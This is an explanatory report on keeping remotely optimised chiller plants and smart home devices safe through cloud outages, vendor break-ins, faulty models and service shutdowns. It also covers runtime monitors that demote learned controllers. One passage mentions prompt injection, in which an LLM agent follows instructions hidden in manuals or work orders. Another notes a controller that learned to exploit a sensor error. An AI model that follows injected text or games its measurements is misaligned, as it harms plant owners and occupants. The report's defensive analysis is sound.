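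The reports from building-technology companies mostly describe inconvenience. *Cloud Connectivity Discovery Service Outage* (2025), from the video-surveillance software company Network Optix, reports that new systems could not connect for 7 hours and 27 minutes, while some users saw only brief disconnections. Pingoru's *ecobee incident* (2025), a copy of the thermostat maker's status page, records 3 hours and 38 minutes in which some customers could not manage subscriptions, including those for its SmartBuildings service. Pingoru's *Resideo incident* (2025) reports slow or failed logins to a home-safety app for four hours, although users could still operate their devices by hand.

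How well a device copes with an outage depends on what it has stored. During a Google Cloud fault two months earlier, ecobee told customers that its thermostats would follow their set schedules and finish any energy-saving events in progress, according to Pingoru's *ecobee incident* (2025) page for August. The heating-control company Mysa says in *What Happens to Your Schedule During an Outage* that its thermostats continue with the last programmed event they received. If this means they don't store later events, an outage at 5:00 would leave a house at its night temperature all morning. The two companies' thermostats would then differ in the same way as a controller that runs a local sequence and one that holds its last setpoint.

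Door locks usually store data on site too. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Quelling Security Customers' Internet Outage Fears* (2025), Steve Van Till, chief executive of the access-control company Brivo, explains that an on-site device can use saved data to keep locking and unlocking doors during an outage. Van Till has a commercial interest in saying this, but his explanation matches how such systems are ordinarily designed. He also warns that companies that have replaced staff with AI agents may have nobody left to do the work when the cloud fails. A plant that has cut its operating staff because of a remote optimiser would face the same problem.

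Eight Sleep's beds had the clearest failure. They heat and cool the sleeper by pumping water through a mattress cover, similar to a small chilled-water loop. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some beds stayed at full heat and others were stuck upright during the outage. The water and the heater had not failed, but owners had no adequate way to change the settings without the cloud. The next day, the company added an outage mode that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth, according to SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds*.

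There seems to be no public account of how this outage affected a building or plant run by a remote optimiser. This is weak evidence that all went well, because nobody has much reason to report a fallback that worked, but a vendor whose customer lost cooling also has a good reason not to publish.

### Disconnecting on purpose

A site may also need to cut a working connection, for example because its vendor has discovered an intruder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* with agencies from six other countries in January 2026. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends that each site have an isolation plan, test it regularly and consider it when first designing the system.

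The NCSC describes three ways to isolate a site:

- **Site isolation** cuts every external connection, either by unplugging it or by changing the network rules. It suits a site with few internal barriers, where an intruder could move freely from one system to another.
- **Service-specific isolation** cuts only the affected service or supplier. It requires a network that already separates them.
- **Isolation with hardware-enforced links** cuts everything except flows that hardware controls. A data diode, for instance, physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so measurements can still leave the site.

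If the vendor of a cooling optimiser reports a break-in, a site with separate connections can block the optimiser and keep its weather data, alarms and maintenance access, while a site with a flat network may have to cut all four. An outgoing data diode would still let the site send measurements to a monitoring centre, but nobody there could send a command back.

Operators can prepare the plant for a planned cut, unlike an accidental one. They can start a spare chiller if the load is rising, switch control to the sequence of operations, and clear the service's last commands before blocking it. Clearing them is important on a BACnet system because a command can stay in effect after the connection that delivered it has ended. If an intruder may already be sending setpoints, operators should block the service first and then clear the commands.

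A test of the plan needs to show that the fallback can run the plant on a hot day, and to last long enough to reveal less obvious dependencies, such as a weather feed or a software licence that needs the internet. An hour on a mild day is unlikely to do either. The NCSC adds that the plan should account for supplier contracts, since a vendor that normally provides support remotely may have to send someone to the site.

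An owner of many sites also needs a plan for isolating all of them, in case an attacker compromises a component they share. The NCSC would exempt from isolation any data flows whose loss could create unsafe conditions or cause national harm, and protect them with controls such as data diodes. A hospital might keep sending out its cooling alarms through a data diode while accepting no setpoints from outside.

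Earlier NCSC advice, from 2024, covers moving supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to the cloud. According to Industrial Cyber's *UK’s NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations*, an operator can move everything, send only data to the cloud and keep control on site, place part of the control in the cloud, or keep a cloud copy as a standby.

The NCSC asks operators to work out how they would recover critical functions if the cloud or the connection failed. It recommends considering "break-glass" access, which is reserved for emergencies, as a way to regain local control. At a chiller plant, this could be a local account and a switch that transfers control to the local control sequence.

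Emergency access must work without the cloud's login system. During the October 2025 outage, some AWS customers could not sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half. Emergency accounts are also attractive to intruders, so the NCSC's 2026 guidance recommends that any attempt to use one trigger the most serious alarm.

### Letting setpoints in

A site is easiest to isolate when data only flows out of it. The NCSC advises starting all connections from inside the site, so that the firewall has no ports open to incoming ones. The December 2025 guidance on AI from CISA and its partners favours pushing data out without giving outsiders standing access. One-way data flow suits a monitoring service, but a remote optimiser cannot control equipment automatically unless its setpoints can reach the site.

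A connection that starts on site can carry data in both directions. With a five-minute cycle, it could work like this:

1. A gateway on site opens an encrypted connection to the service and uploads the latest measurements.
2. The service computes the setpoints and sends them back over the same connection. The firewall lets the reply in because it belongs to a request from inside, a method known as stateful filtering.
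3. The gateway closes the connection, discards anything other than the expected values and runs the local checks.
4. If the values pass, the gateway writes them to the BMS.

If the service takes a full minute to decide, as BCOOLER could, the connection is open for roughly a fifth of the time. A failed request also alerts the gateway to trouble early, although the fallback still takes over only when the timeout expires. But the service cannot correct a mistake between requests. If the vendor notices a bad setpoint just after sending it, the site will not collect the correction for almost five minutes.

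The site can avoid this delay by opening a connection and leaving it open, so the service can send a correction at any time. But this also lets an intruder at the vendor send bad commands at any time, and the NCSC prefers connections that are active only when needed.

Another option is a broker, an intermediary that both sides connect to. The service leaves its setpoints there, and the gateway collects them. The NCSC recommends placing the broker in a separate network zone between the plant and the outside world, keeping its software up to date and using modern authentication. The plant's controllers then have no direct connection to the vendor.

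All three designs hide the plant from strangers on the internet, but they protect it much less against a compromised vendor. Whoever controls the service can put any setpoint into its reply, whichever side opened the connection. Deep packet inspection, in which a firewall reads the content of messages, could block commands that change anything other than the dozen permitted values. The firewall would have to decrypt the messages, which would make it a valuable target. The local range and rate checks are still necessary for the values that pass.

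Automatic optimisation also conflicts with the NCSC's broader principle of separating duties, which says that analytics systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over equipment. A site can partly meet this principle by treating each incoming setpoint as a request that a local program can refuse. But if the program accepts every value within a wide range, the vendor still controls the plant in practice.

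The strictest option is a data diode that only lets data leave the site, with a person entering any setpoints by hand. Amazon's staff entered the values for its rooftop units by hand, though for other reasons. Manual entry can work for a few values that change slowly, but twelve values every five minutes would require up to 3,456 entries a day.

The gateway's management page needs as much protection as the setpoints. Polish grid operators typically require communication with wind and solar farms to pass through a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network. The farm through which the attackers reached the second heating plant met this requirement, but its mobile router also had an ordinary network connection to the farm, with a login page for administrators. The attackers logged in to the router and used it to bypass the serial link.

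### One compromise, many sites

The router gave the attackers access to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. CERT Polska found that a misconfiguration let any device on this network contact any other. The attackers scanned the network, found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and went through that controller into the plant's own network. The wind farm had no need to communicate with the heating plant, but both used the same mobile network.

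A vendor's customers may share a private network, as in this case, or a password. CERT Polska notes that reusing accounts and passwords across facilities is common in the industry, so one stolen password may give access to many facilities. Customers may also share a management system, as the KA-SAT modems did. An optimiser vendor's customers share one by design, because the same service writes setpoints to every customer's plant.

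Sharing a vendor changes the pattern of risk even if the average stays the same. Suppose 200 sites each run their own system, and each has a 1 percent chance of a break-in per year. On average, two sites a year are affected, usually at different times. If all 200 use one vendor with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still two a year, but most years have no break-in and about one year in 100 has a break-in that affects all 200 sites at once. At Enercon's average of 23 sites a day, the last customer would then wait about nine days for a repair visit. A vendor may well have better security than its customers, which would lower the average, but it would still need a plan for a break-in that affects every site.

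Checks at each site cannot prevent every kind of harm from such an attack. An intruder could tell 1,000 plants within five minutes to produce the coldest water allowed. If each plant drew an extra 100 kW, demand on the electricity grid would suddenly rise by 100 MW. Every setpoint would be within its permitted range, and the problem could not be detected from any one site's data.

Separate passwords and keys for each site help when a thief steals one of them, but not when an intruder controls the service that holds them all. A vendor can limit the damage by capping how many sites may receive a large change within an hour and enforcing the cap in a separate system that the optimiser cannot alter. After its outage, AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

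The NCSC's 2024 advice warns that if a service provider owns the cloud accounts in which its customers' systems run, a break-in at the provider is much more likely to reach those customers. If the plant owner instead holds the account and grants the vendor access, the owner can withdraw that access after a break-in at the vendor without waiting for the vendor to act.

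## When the model fails and the connection holds

A service can stay online and still control the plant badly. When no valid action arrives, the failure is obvious at once and usually wastes only some energy while the fallback runs the plant. A wrong setpoint that arrives on time and within its permitted range is harder to notice, so the failure can last for days. BCOOLER's developers encountered both kinds of failure.

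### When no valid action arrives

BCOOLER had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measured values, which sometimes conflicted and left it no action to send. Luo and colleagues then worked with Trane to decide which limits the plant needed.

Such a conflict can stay hidden until hot weather, when the plant needs the most cooling. Suppose each running chiller requires at least 1,800 gallons per minute of condenser water, and the facility manager has capped the total at 3,400. With one chiller running, any flow between 1,800 and 3,400 satisfies both limits. When the load calls for two, the minimum rises to 3,600 and no flow satisfies both, so the service could then fail.

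Unfamiliar conditions could have the same effect. BCOOLER's safety margin grows with the spread of its ten predictions, so if the networks disagree widely about every candidate, the filter can reject all the candidates, including some that would have been harmless.

Two automatic triggers returned control to the sequence of operations. The first was a failure to generate any action, whether because of conflicting constraints or a software bug, and the second was a constraint violation larger than the tolerated amount. The first trigger catches the failure before it affects the plant. If the model still generates actions but they are wrong, the second trigger can catch the failure only after the plant has left its limits.

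A service that finds no valid action should report this to the site explicitly. The site can then switch to the fallback without waiting for a timeout.

### Plausible setpoints from a faulty model

BCOOLER's early models ignored the setpoints in their inputs. This kind of fault is easy to miss because the model still scores every candidate and can supply a complete set of permitted values every five minutes.

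The tests of known plant relationships that models had to pass before use were designed to expose this. Luo and colleagues averaged the errors in the predicted effects of a setpoint change into a single score, in which lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{d}\frac{|\hat{\Delta}_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is a known relationship, such as the effect of water temperature on energy use, and $d$ is a recorded situation. $\Delta$ is the expected change, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the model's prediction of it, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. A model that ignores setpoints predicts no change in any test, so its error equals the expected change.

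Redesigning the networks improved the score, but the model still had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, even though these pumps draw a lot of power. A service with this gap could run three pumps when one would be enough and still pass every local check. To address this, the team trained the model only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control.

These tests cover only a few dozen known relationships, and because they use past data, they cannot detect a fault that begins after the model goes into service. During live control, the team also dealt with missing data, impossible readings, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one value. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but the team found others only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or after the plant had removed it from control.

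A range check can easily miss a stuck sensor because the reading may be ordinary. For example, 44°F is a plausible temperature for chilled water, but a sensor is unlikely to read exactly 44.0°F for six hours if it is working. A check for readings that never vary would catch this.

During the trial, the team also made several improvements to the on-site program that read BCOOLER's actions and sent commands to the equipment. Each change could have altered how the plant responded to a given setpoint, while the model had learned from the old behaviour. For example, if a new version waits ten minutes before starting a second pump, the model's 15-minute forecasts will overestimate the flow. An update to the local program therefore deserves the same caution as a new model, even when it is an improvement.

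Developers can also make some hidden failures visible. The hotel controller built by Ali, Rehman and colleagues includes a forecasting model that learns from every five-minute reading. If the saved model does not have the structure the program requires, the program will not start. Starting with random values would be worse, because the forecasts would be meaningless while the service appeared healthy.

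### A sensor that reads two degrees high

Luo and colleagues describe a sensor error that BCOOLER learned to correct. Each chiller's local controller drives the reading from a sensor on that chiller's outlet to the setpoint. A separate sensor in the shared supply pipe checks that the water is no warmer than 45°F. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F gave a supply reading of 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F and saved energy.

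This correction works only while the error lasts. At one of the plants, technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors during the period on record, and the readings jumped. Luo and colleagues don't report that this caused a violation, but the arithmetic shows how it could:

| Situation | Setpoint | Chiller's sensor | Supply sensor | 45°F limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model learns the offset | 45°F | 45°F | 43°F | Met, with 2°F to spare |
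| After it learns the offset | 47°F | 47°F | 45°F | Just met |
| After recalibration | 47°F | 47°F | 47°F | Exceeded by 2°F |

The 47°F setpoint passes a 40–52°F range check in the last two rows. It also passes a rate check, because it has not changed. Neither check detects the fault, because neither compares the setpoint with the water temperature.

Retraining may correct the model slowly, because each daily update used all the data collected so far. With 60 days of data from before the recalibration, the first day afterwards would supply less than 2 percent of the examples. The networks could adjust sooner if their inputs included both sensors, since the gap between their readings would have closed. The violation trigger would help only if the tolerated violation was below 2°F, and Luo and colleagues do not give the tolerance.

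The example also assumes the supply sensor was accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the building had been receiving water at 47°F all along, and BCOOLER had learned to exploit the error. Recalibrating the sensor would then reveal an existing violation.

A site can detect both cases by comparing the two sensors when only one chiller is running, since their readings should then nearly agree. The sensors sit at different points in the pipework, so a small constant difference is normal, and the alarm should respond to a change in that difference. A simpler precaution is to switch the plant to its fallback before anyone recalibrates a sensor, and return control only after checking the model's predictions against the new readings.

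### Monitors that demote a model

A monitor can track a model's performance while it runs and return the plant to the fallback when that performance becomes too poor. The monitor can measure constraint violations, disagreement with the rule-based controller or prediction error.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues describe a controller that may leave shadow mode after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 0.40, or when an operator promotes it. It loses control automatically if the measured violation rate reaches 0.60.

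The paper does not explain the gap between the two thresholds, but there are good reasons for one. With a single threshold of 0.50, a model whose true rate was close to 0.50 would keep gaining and losing control by chance. Five hours contain 60 cycles. If the cycles were independent, the standard error of a rate near 0.50 would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

so the gap of 0.20 is about three standard errors. Real cycles are not independent, because a room that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes. The rate therefore fluctuates more than this, which is an argument for a wide gap.

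The thresholds also apply to different quantities. In shadow mode the plant does not carry out the model's commands, so the promotion test has to use a predicted rate. After promotion, the monitor can measure the actual rate. A strict entry threshold leaves room for the prediction to be too optimistic. A model with a predicted rate of 0.39 could have an actual rate of 0.55 and still keep control.

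Both thresholds seem very lenient, since a controller could break a limit in more than half of all cycles without being demoted. They may have been set this high because the existing control also broke limits often. In a simulated comparison on one hotel unit, comfort violations fell from 57.4 percent under the historical control to 42.3 percent with the learned controller. If the monitor defines violations in the same way, a threshold much below 0.60 would have demoted the ordinary controller too. BCOOLER's developers faced a similar problem, because Trane's rules also broke some of the limits. A threshold relative to the fallback's violation rate would be easier to justify than a fixed number.

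The hotel controller has been in shadow mode on 104 units since September 2026, so its demotion rule has not yet had to protect a real room. Tests found that the software wrongly reported 78 of these units as in active mode when the service was issuing no commands. A site should therefore check the commands its equipment receives, as well as the status label, to confirm what is in control.

Disagreement with the rule-based controller is easy to measure if that controller keeps calculating its own setpoints in the background. The BCOOLER team made this comparison regularly and found some of its over-strict limits that way. One criterion Ali, Rehman and colleagues use for new versions of their controller is that the median valve command should stay within 5 percentage points of the deployed policy's command. In a replay of recorded data, an early version of their learning method drifted 49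 to 90 points from the existing control.

However, a learned controller can save energy only by departing from the rules, as BCOOLER did when it used colder condenser water. A large departure is therefore a reason for a person to look, but a weak reason to demote the controller automatically. The hotel team also measures the share of larger departures that go in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further in a room that is too warm. This comes closer to separating useful departures from errors.

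Prediction error can reveal a problem before a limit is broken. Suppose BCOOLER had set 44°F in the sensor example and predicted a supply reading of 42°F. After recalibration the reading would be 44°F, which is within the limit but 2°F above the forecast. A monitor could detect the change within minutes.

The monitor must not react to every bad reading. In the hotel data, three spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C each lasted one cycle, and the forecasts took one, five and nine cycles to settle. A monitor that waited for ten bad cycles in a row would not have reacted to any of the three, but it would take 50 minutes to detect a real fault.

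The table gives the likely result of each method for five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Violations | Disagreement with the rules | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration pushes the water over its limit | Detected | Missed, since the setpoint is unchanged | Detected |
| Recalibration warms the water within its limit | Missed | Missed, since the setpoint is unchanged | Detected |
| The model ignores setpoints | Often missed | Sometimes detected | Often missed |
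| The model wastes energy within the limits | Missed | Usually detected | Sometimes detected |
| The supply sensor has always read 2°F low | Missed | Missed | Missed |

No method detects the last fault, because the model, the monitor and the rules all depend on the same sensor. Switching from the model to the sequence of operations would not help, because it would also supply water that was too warm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with this by requiring the fallback to use only its own separate measurements. The fallback is guaranteed to reach a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps only if those measurements stay within known error limits. A chiller plant could apply this approach cheaply by reserving a second supply sensor for the fallback.

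### How often field trials lose their controller

Published field trials give much more detail about savings than about interruptions. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings. All reported benefits, but only 13 gave any information on the costs of installing, running and maintaining the controller, or on related difficulties.

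*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial in which a learned controller set the thermostat of a heat pump in an Indiana house. The controller was interrupted five times by failures of the measurement system or of the outside programming interfaces (APIs) that the software used to exchange data and commands. Downtime totaled about seven days, nearly a quarter of the trial, and each repair took a doctoral student between half a day and two days.

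Downtime reduces an owner's savings. The controller used 20.9 percent less energy than a constant setpoint, but the analysis left out days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. If the house saved nothing during the seven lost days and its energy use was similar each day, it would have saved about 16 percent over the whole month.

None of the five interruptions came from a bad decision by the model. Mulayim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of several advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where problems such as API errors, rather than the algorithms, often caused the failures. These records may undercount model failures, because an API error stops the controller and gets recorded, while a poor decision may go unnoticed.

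The Indiana house had quiet faults of this kind. A learned parameter for the warming effect of sunlight drifted below zero, which implied that the sun cooled the house. The controller stayed in service and still saved energy, but it kept the house at 18.3°C on average when the occupants' schedule averaged 19.5°C, and they reported discomfort three times. After adjusting for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving was only 8 percent, so much of the original saving came from keeping the house colder. A hard limit blocked setpoints below 17°C but could not keep the house at the scheduled temperature.

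Interruptions can also damage a model that learns while it runs, because the software may record a lost command as carried out. A controller with a fixed model loses only the one command. For models that learn, Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on that hour's data.

Longer trials are rare. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* describes a predictive controller that Zanetti, Blum and colleagues developed and demonstrated in a large office building between 2020 and 2025. In its efficiency mode, it reduced energy use by 45 percent. This suggests that a small expert team can keep such a system running for years, but it is weaker evidence for buildings without such a team.

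In the commercial figures, the AI was in control 84 percent of the time at Merck and 76 percent at Equinix. The remaining time can include maintenance, tests and operators' choices as well as faults, so these figures do not give failure rates either. A useful record would list each interruption with its cause, its length and whether software or a person ended the AI's control.

### Language-model agents as controllers

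Some researchers now use large language models to control buildings and industrial equipment. The model receives a text description of the plant's condition and returns a setpoint or a recommendation. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none of the systems ready for use. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 used only simulation.

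The evidence from real buildings comes from one programme, in which a language model issued setpoints in an office for about seven and a half weeks under human supervision. The reported energy savings were 47.9 percent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models across the 66 studies in the review, and much stronger models were available by late 2026. The review's findings on accuracy may therefore be out of date, but better models would not make up for the lack of long field trials.

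Speed is not the main obstacle for supervisory control. One chiller controller in the review took about two seconds per decision, well within BCOOLER's one-minute allowance.

Failures that are easy to detect also seem manageable. *ThermoLLM* (2026) compares two language-model controllers, ThermoLLM and the earlier DARLIN, which retrieves published knowledge about heating and cooling before choosing a setpoint. A fallback took over whenever the model's output had the wrong format or contained an invalid setpoint. This happened in 0.07 percent of cases for ThermoLLM and 0.12 percent for DARLIN. In a plant with a five-minute cycle, ThermoLLM would trigger the fallback about once every five days and DARLIN about once every three days.

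These rates don't include valid setpoints that were poor choices. Running each controller five times through the same June week in Arizona, with the same model and settings, gives a better indication. DARLIN's energy use averaged 335 kWh with a spread of 36 kWh, or about 11 percent, while ThermoLLM's averaged 305 kWh with a spread of 0.3 kWh. Large variation is therefore not inevitable, but a single test cannot show whether a controller has it. With DARLIN's spread, one week's result could easily hide a real saving as large as BCOOLER's 9 percent, or show a false one.

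The way a system handles invalid output can also hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a cloud-hosted language model sets the power of two real laboratory heaters while a fan disturbs one of them. If it proposes an invalid value, another agent prompts it to try again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applies the best action available. This keeps the experiment running, but that action may still be poor. BCOOLER sent nothing in that situation, which is safer for a plant with a working fallback.

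Version changes are harder to manage with a rented language model than with an ordinary optimiser. BCOOLER's networks changed every day, but its developers controlled the training and had their own tests. A vendor that rents a language model may not learn of a change, because providers update their models silently, as Neubauer and colleagues note. The same plant data and instructions can then produce different setpoints from one day to the next. The vendor can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the provider allows it. It can also submit the same recorded plant states every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Each state needs several runs, since ordinary variation could otherwise look like a new version.

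Language models also explain their choices, which can help operators but may give them false confidence. In one study in the review, a model trained to diagnose equipment faults labeled them nearly perfectly but sometimes gave incorrect reasons. Approving a setpoint because its explanation sounds convincing is a weak safety check. The operator should also compare the setpoint with the measurements or a simulation.

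An agent that reads manuals and maintenance requests is also exposed to prompt injection, in which it follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text. BCOOLER's networks accept only numbers, so an instruction in a work order cannot reach them.

Giving the language model a more limited role avoids some of these problems. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model supervises existing controllers on a production line and its proposals are tested in simulation before use. Neubauer and colleagues recommend limits programmed outside the language model and a fallback that works without it. The hotel team plans to use an agent to sort alarms, write reports and help set up new sites, but not to issue valve commands.

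## When the vendor withdraws the service

When the vendor withdraws the service, setpoints may never return, and the fallback becomes the plant's permanent control. This differs from a lost connection, which usually comes back, or a faulty model, which the vendor can retrain. A sequence of operations that only had to last a weekend now has to run the plant through every season, and the vendor no longer maintains the gateway or answers questions about it.

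The extra energy use becomes permanent too. If the 300 kW plant in the earlier example uses 10 percent more under its sequence, that is about 263 MWh a year, or roughly $26,000 at 10 cents per kWh. The owner can recover part of this by writing the service's control patterns into the rules. For example, an engineer could program a sequence to use colder condenser water, as BCOOLER did, without any machine learning.

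A withdrawal can look like an outage at first, because the messages stop in both cases. Staff who wait for heartbeats to resume could wait forever, so the owner needs to set a deadline. For example, staff could start the exit plan after a week without heartbeats or an explanation from the vendor.

Most of the documented cases involve household equipment.

| Case | Why the service ended or changed | What still worked |
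|---|---|---|
| Insteon home controls, 2022 | The company shut down | Switches and at least some stored schedules |
| miGenie heating controls, 2024 | Discontinued product | Schedules, and changes made at the controller |
| Ambi Climate controllers, 2024 | The company wound down | Nothing |
| Deye solar inverters, 2024 | Disputed: a sales agreement or missing certification | Affected inverters stopped |
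| Early Nest thermostats, 2025 | Discontinued product | Temperature and schedules, set at the thermostat |
| GivEnergy home batteries, 2026 | A paid tier, planned shortly before the parent company's insolvency | Charging schedules and local control |
| Two Claude models, 2026 | Government order | The vendor's other models |

### Insolvency and closure

Insteon, a US maker of home controls, turned off its cloud on 14 April 2022. PCMag's *Smart Home Company Insteon Shuts Down Servers Without Warning* (2022) reported that the whole company seemed to have disappeared. Insteon devices communicate with one another locally, so light switches kept working, but the phone app and voice control did not. Home Assistant (2022), which makes home-control software that runs without a cloud, wrote that automations had also stopped, but TinkerTry's *InsteOFF* (2022) reported that one owner's programs for sunrise,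 midnight and sunset still ran. The two reports may concern different kinds of automation, some stored in the home and some not.

That owner trusted the programs only until the clocks changed in November, presumably because the hub could no longer correct its own time. A cooling plant can have the same hidden weakness if its controllers take the time from the vendor's gateway. Once the service ends, a sequence that starts the chillers at 6:00 will slowly drift or miss the clock change.

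An insolvent vendor's servers may keep running for a while, because a running service is worth more to a buyer. The Irish company Hub Controls had installed heating controllers in 12,000 homes when it became insolvent in 2024. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thousands of homes may be left without heat if remote control*, the company told the High Court that up to 10,000 homes could lose their heating if the service stopped. An electrician would have to bypass each controller and fit a new device. The court appointed a provisional liquidator to look for a buyer, and a related US company agreed to keep the service going for 28 days. Hub Controls had a reason to stress the danger, because it was asking for the court's help. Even so, replacing 10,000 controllers in 28 days would take about 45 electricians, each visiting eight homes a day and working every day.

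A similar Irish company, Climote, had failed a few months earlier. The Irish Times' *Court appoints provisional liquidators to heating control installer* (2023) reported a warning in court that heating could be severely disrupted if nobody was left to service the controllers. Electric Ireland, which had launched the product, told customers that the liquidators would continue maintenance until they sold the company's assets.

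The closest case to a remote plant optimiser is BuildingIQ, an Australian company whose cloud platform included automatic predictive control. Memoori's *The Rise & Fall of Energy Management Software Firm, BuildingIQ* puts the company's peak revenue at about $5 million in 2018, with software in 1,265 buildings. That is only about $4,000 per building. The Australian stock exchange delisted the company in September 2022, after its losses had risen. Delisting does not in itself end a service, and there seems to be no public account of what happened in the buildings.

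### A battery supplier's insolvency

The best documented insolvency is that of GivEnergy, a British supplier of home batteries. ESS News' *GivEnergy enters administration, UK Energy Storage Association issues guidance* (2026) reports that GivEnergy Ltd entered administration, a form of insolvency, on 9 April 2026. The company stopped trading, dismissed its staff and no longer honours its hardware warranties. A separate company, GivEnergy Software, runs the app and the servers and did not enter administration, but the income from new battery sales that had paid for the servers ended.

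Shortly before the insolvency, GivEnergy Software had told customers that it planned to charge for some functions. In a follow-up email, reposted on a user forum as *Givenergy update*, it wrote that users now had to cover the cost of the servers or the platform would be lost. It would charge £4.99 a month for functions that rely on its servers and keep the rest free. This split resembles the one between a remote service and a sequence of operations. A household can still use an app on its home network, for free, to set its battery to charge at the same cheap hours every night. The automatic service, which also takes account of expected use, solar output and changing prices, is in the paid tier.

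A single device can run some functions locally and others in the cloud. GivEnergy's car charger stores its schedules and a list of registered tags, so it can follow a schedule or accept a tag while offline. It cannot start automatically when someone plugs in a car, because that function runs on the servers. The company suggests a schedule that covers all 24 hours, which gives the same result locally. A plant owner could likewise look for a local substitute for each function of a remote service that needs the cloud.

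Other companies could step in because the batteries accept local connections. Midsummer, a British distributor, took a couple of months to revive an old app for GivEnergy customers, according to ESS News' *GivEnergy* (2026). The app is free but needs a £40 display that reads the battery system over the home's wifi. The display passes the data through a cloud service, so a household that switches again relies on a remote company.

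GivEnergy Software also promised an offline mode that would keep working if the company closed. At the time of the email, this mode could display data but not yet control the battery, and subscriptions were to fund the control feature. An owner should ask for local control before signing, because the vendor may close before adding it.

### Discontinued products and takeovers

Two cloud services for heating and cooling ended on 31 March 2024. Schneider Electric closed the one for its miGenie heating controls, launched in 2015. Its *Your miGenie Upgrade FAQs* told owners that the system would keep following their schedules and that they could change these at the controller. Ambi Climate's devices stopped working altogether because they needed a connection to the maker's server, according to Home Assistant's *Ambiclimate integration will stop working April 1, 2024*. Ambi Climate customers could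 export their data, and some were offered compensation.

Google ended support for its earliest Nest thermostats on 25 October 2025. Google's *Upcoming end of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st and 2nd gen)* explains that the old hardware had become hard to update, and that owners can still set temperatures and schedules on the thermostat itself. Owners lost phone control and cloud features such as Home/Away Assist, according to *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*.

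The Nest models dated from 2011 to 2014, and miGenie lasted about nine years. A large chiller often runs for 20 years or more, so it may well outlast the service that controls it. Losing software updates also matters more in a plant than on a wall thermostat. A gateway that stays online without security fixes becomes easier to break into every year, so the owner should disconnect it even if it seems to work.

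A takeover can also end a service if the buyer prefers its own product, or it can keep the service running. Trane kept BrainBox AI's service going after buying the company, and in the Irish cases a sale was the rescue plan. A facility owner can ask for a clause that binds any buyer of the vendor to the existing terms and lets the facility owner leave without penalty after a change of ownership.

### Inverters that stopped

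In November 2024, some solar inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye showed a message on their screens and stopped working. An inverter converts direct current from solar panels or a battery into household current, so a house without a grid connection loses power when its inverter stops. One owner in Costa Rica, in a reader comment on BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, described 16 days without power or water before Deye supplied an unlocking code.

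The cause is disputed. BornCity traces the shutdown to a sales agreement that gave the US company Sol-Ark exclusive rights to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, where other dealers had also been selling them. The competing supplier EG4 Electronics (2024) also says the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that the inverters lacked US safety certification and that a built-in check had failed automatically, without any remote command. Deye also said that only a few devices were affected, all in the United States, but BornCity cites reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. Sol-Ark told heise online that it had no control over Deye's actions.

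Whether owners can protect an inverter by disconnecting it from the internet depends on what caused the shutdown. If Deye sent a command, an inverter without an internet connection would have kept running, which is how BornCity reads Sol-Ark's statement. If the device checks its own authorisation, disconnecting it may not help, and if that check needs an answer from a server, disconnecting it could itself cause the shutdown.

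A plant owner can find out which of these applies by disconnecting the gateway and the controllers for longer than the interval between licence checks. The contract can also forbid the vendor from disabling equipment during a dispute. Such a clause would not have helped the homeowners, because the disputed agreement was between Deye and its distributors.

### The US order of June 2026

A government can end a service that the vendor wants to continue. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two language models: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. Three days later, it received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security. Anthropic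 understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall, but complied. It cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a short request about once a minute. The first error came at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive (Willison, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, though how much longer was not stated.

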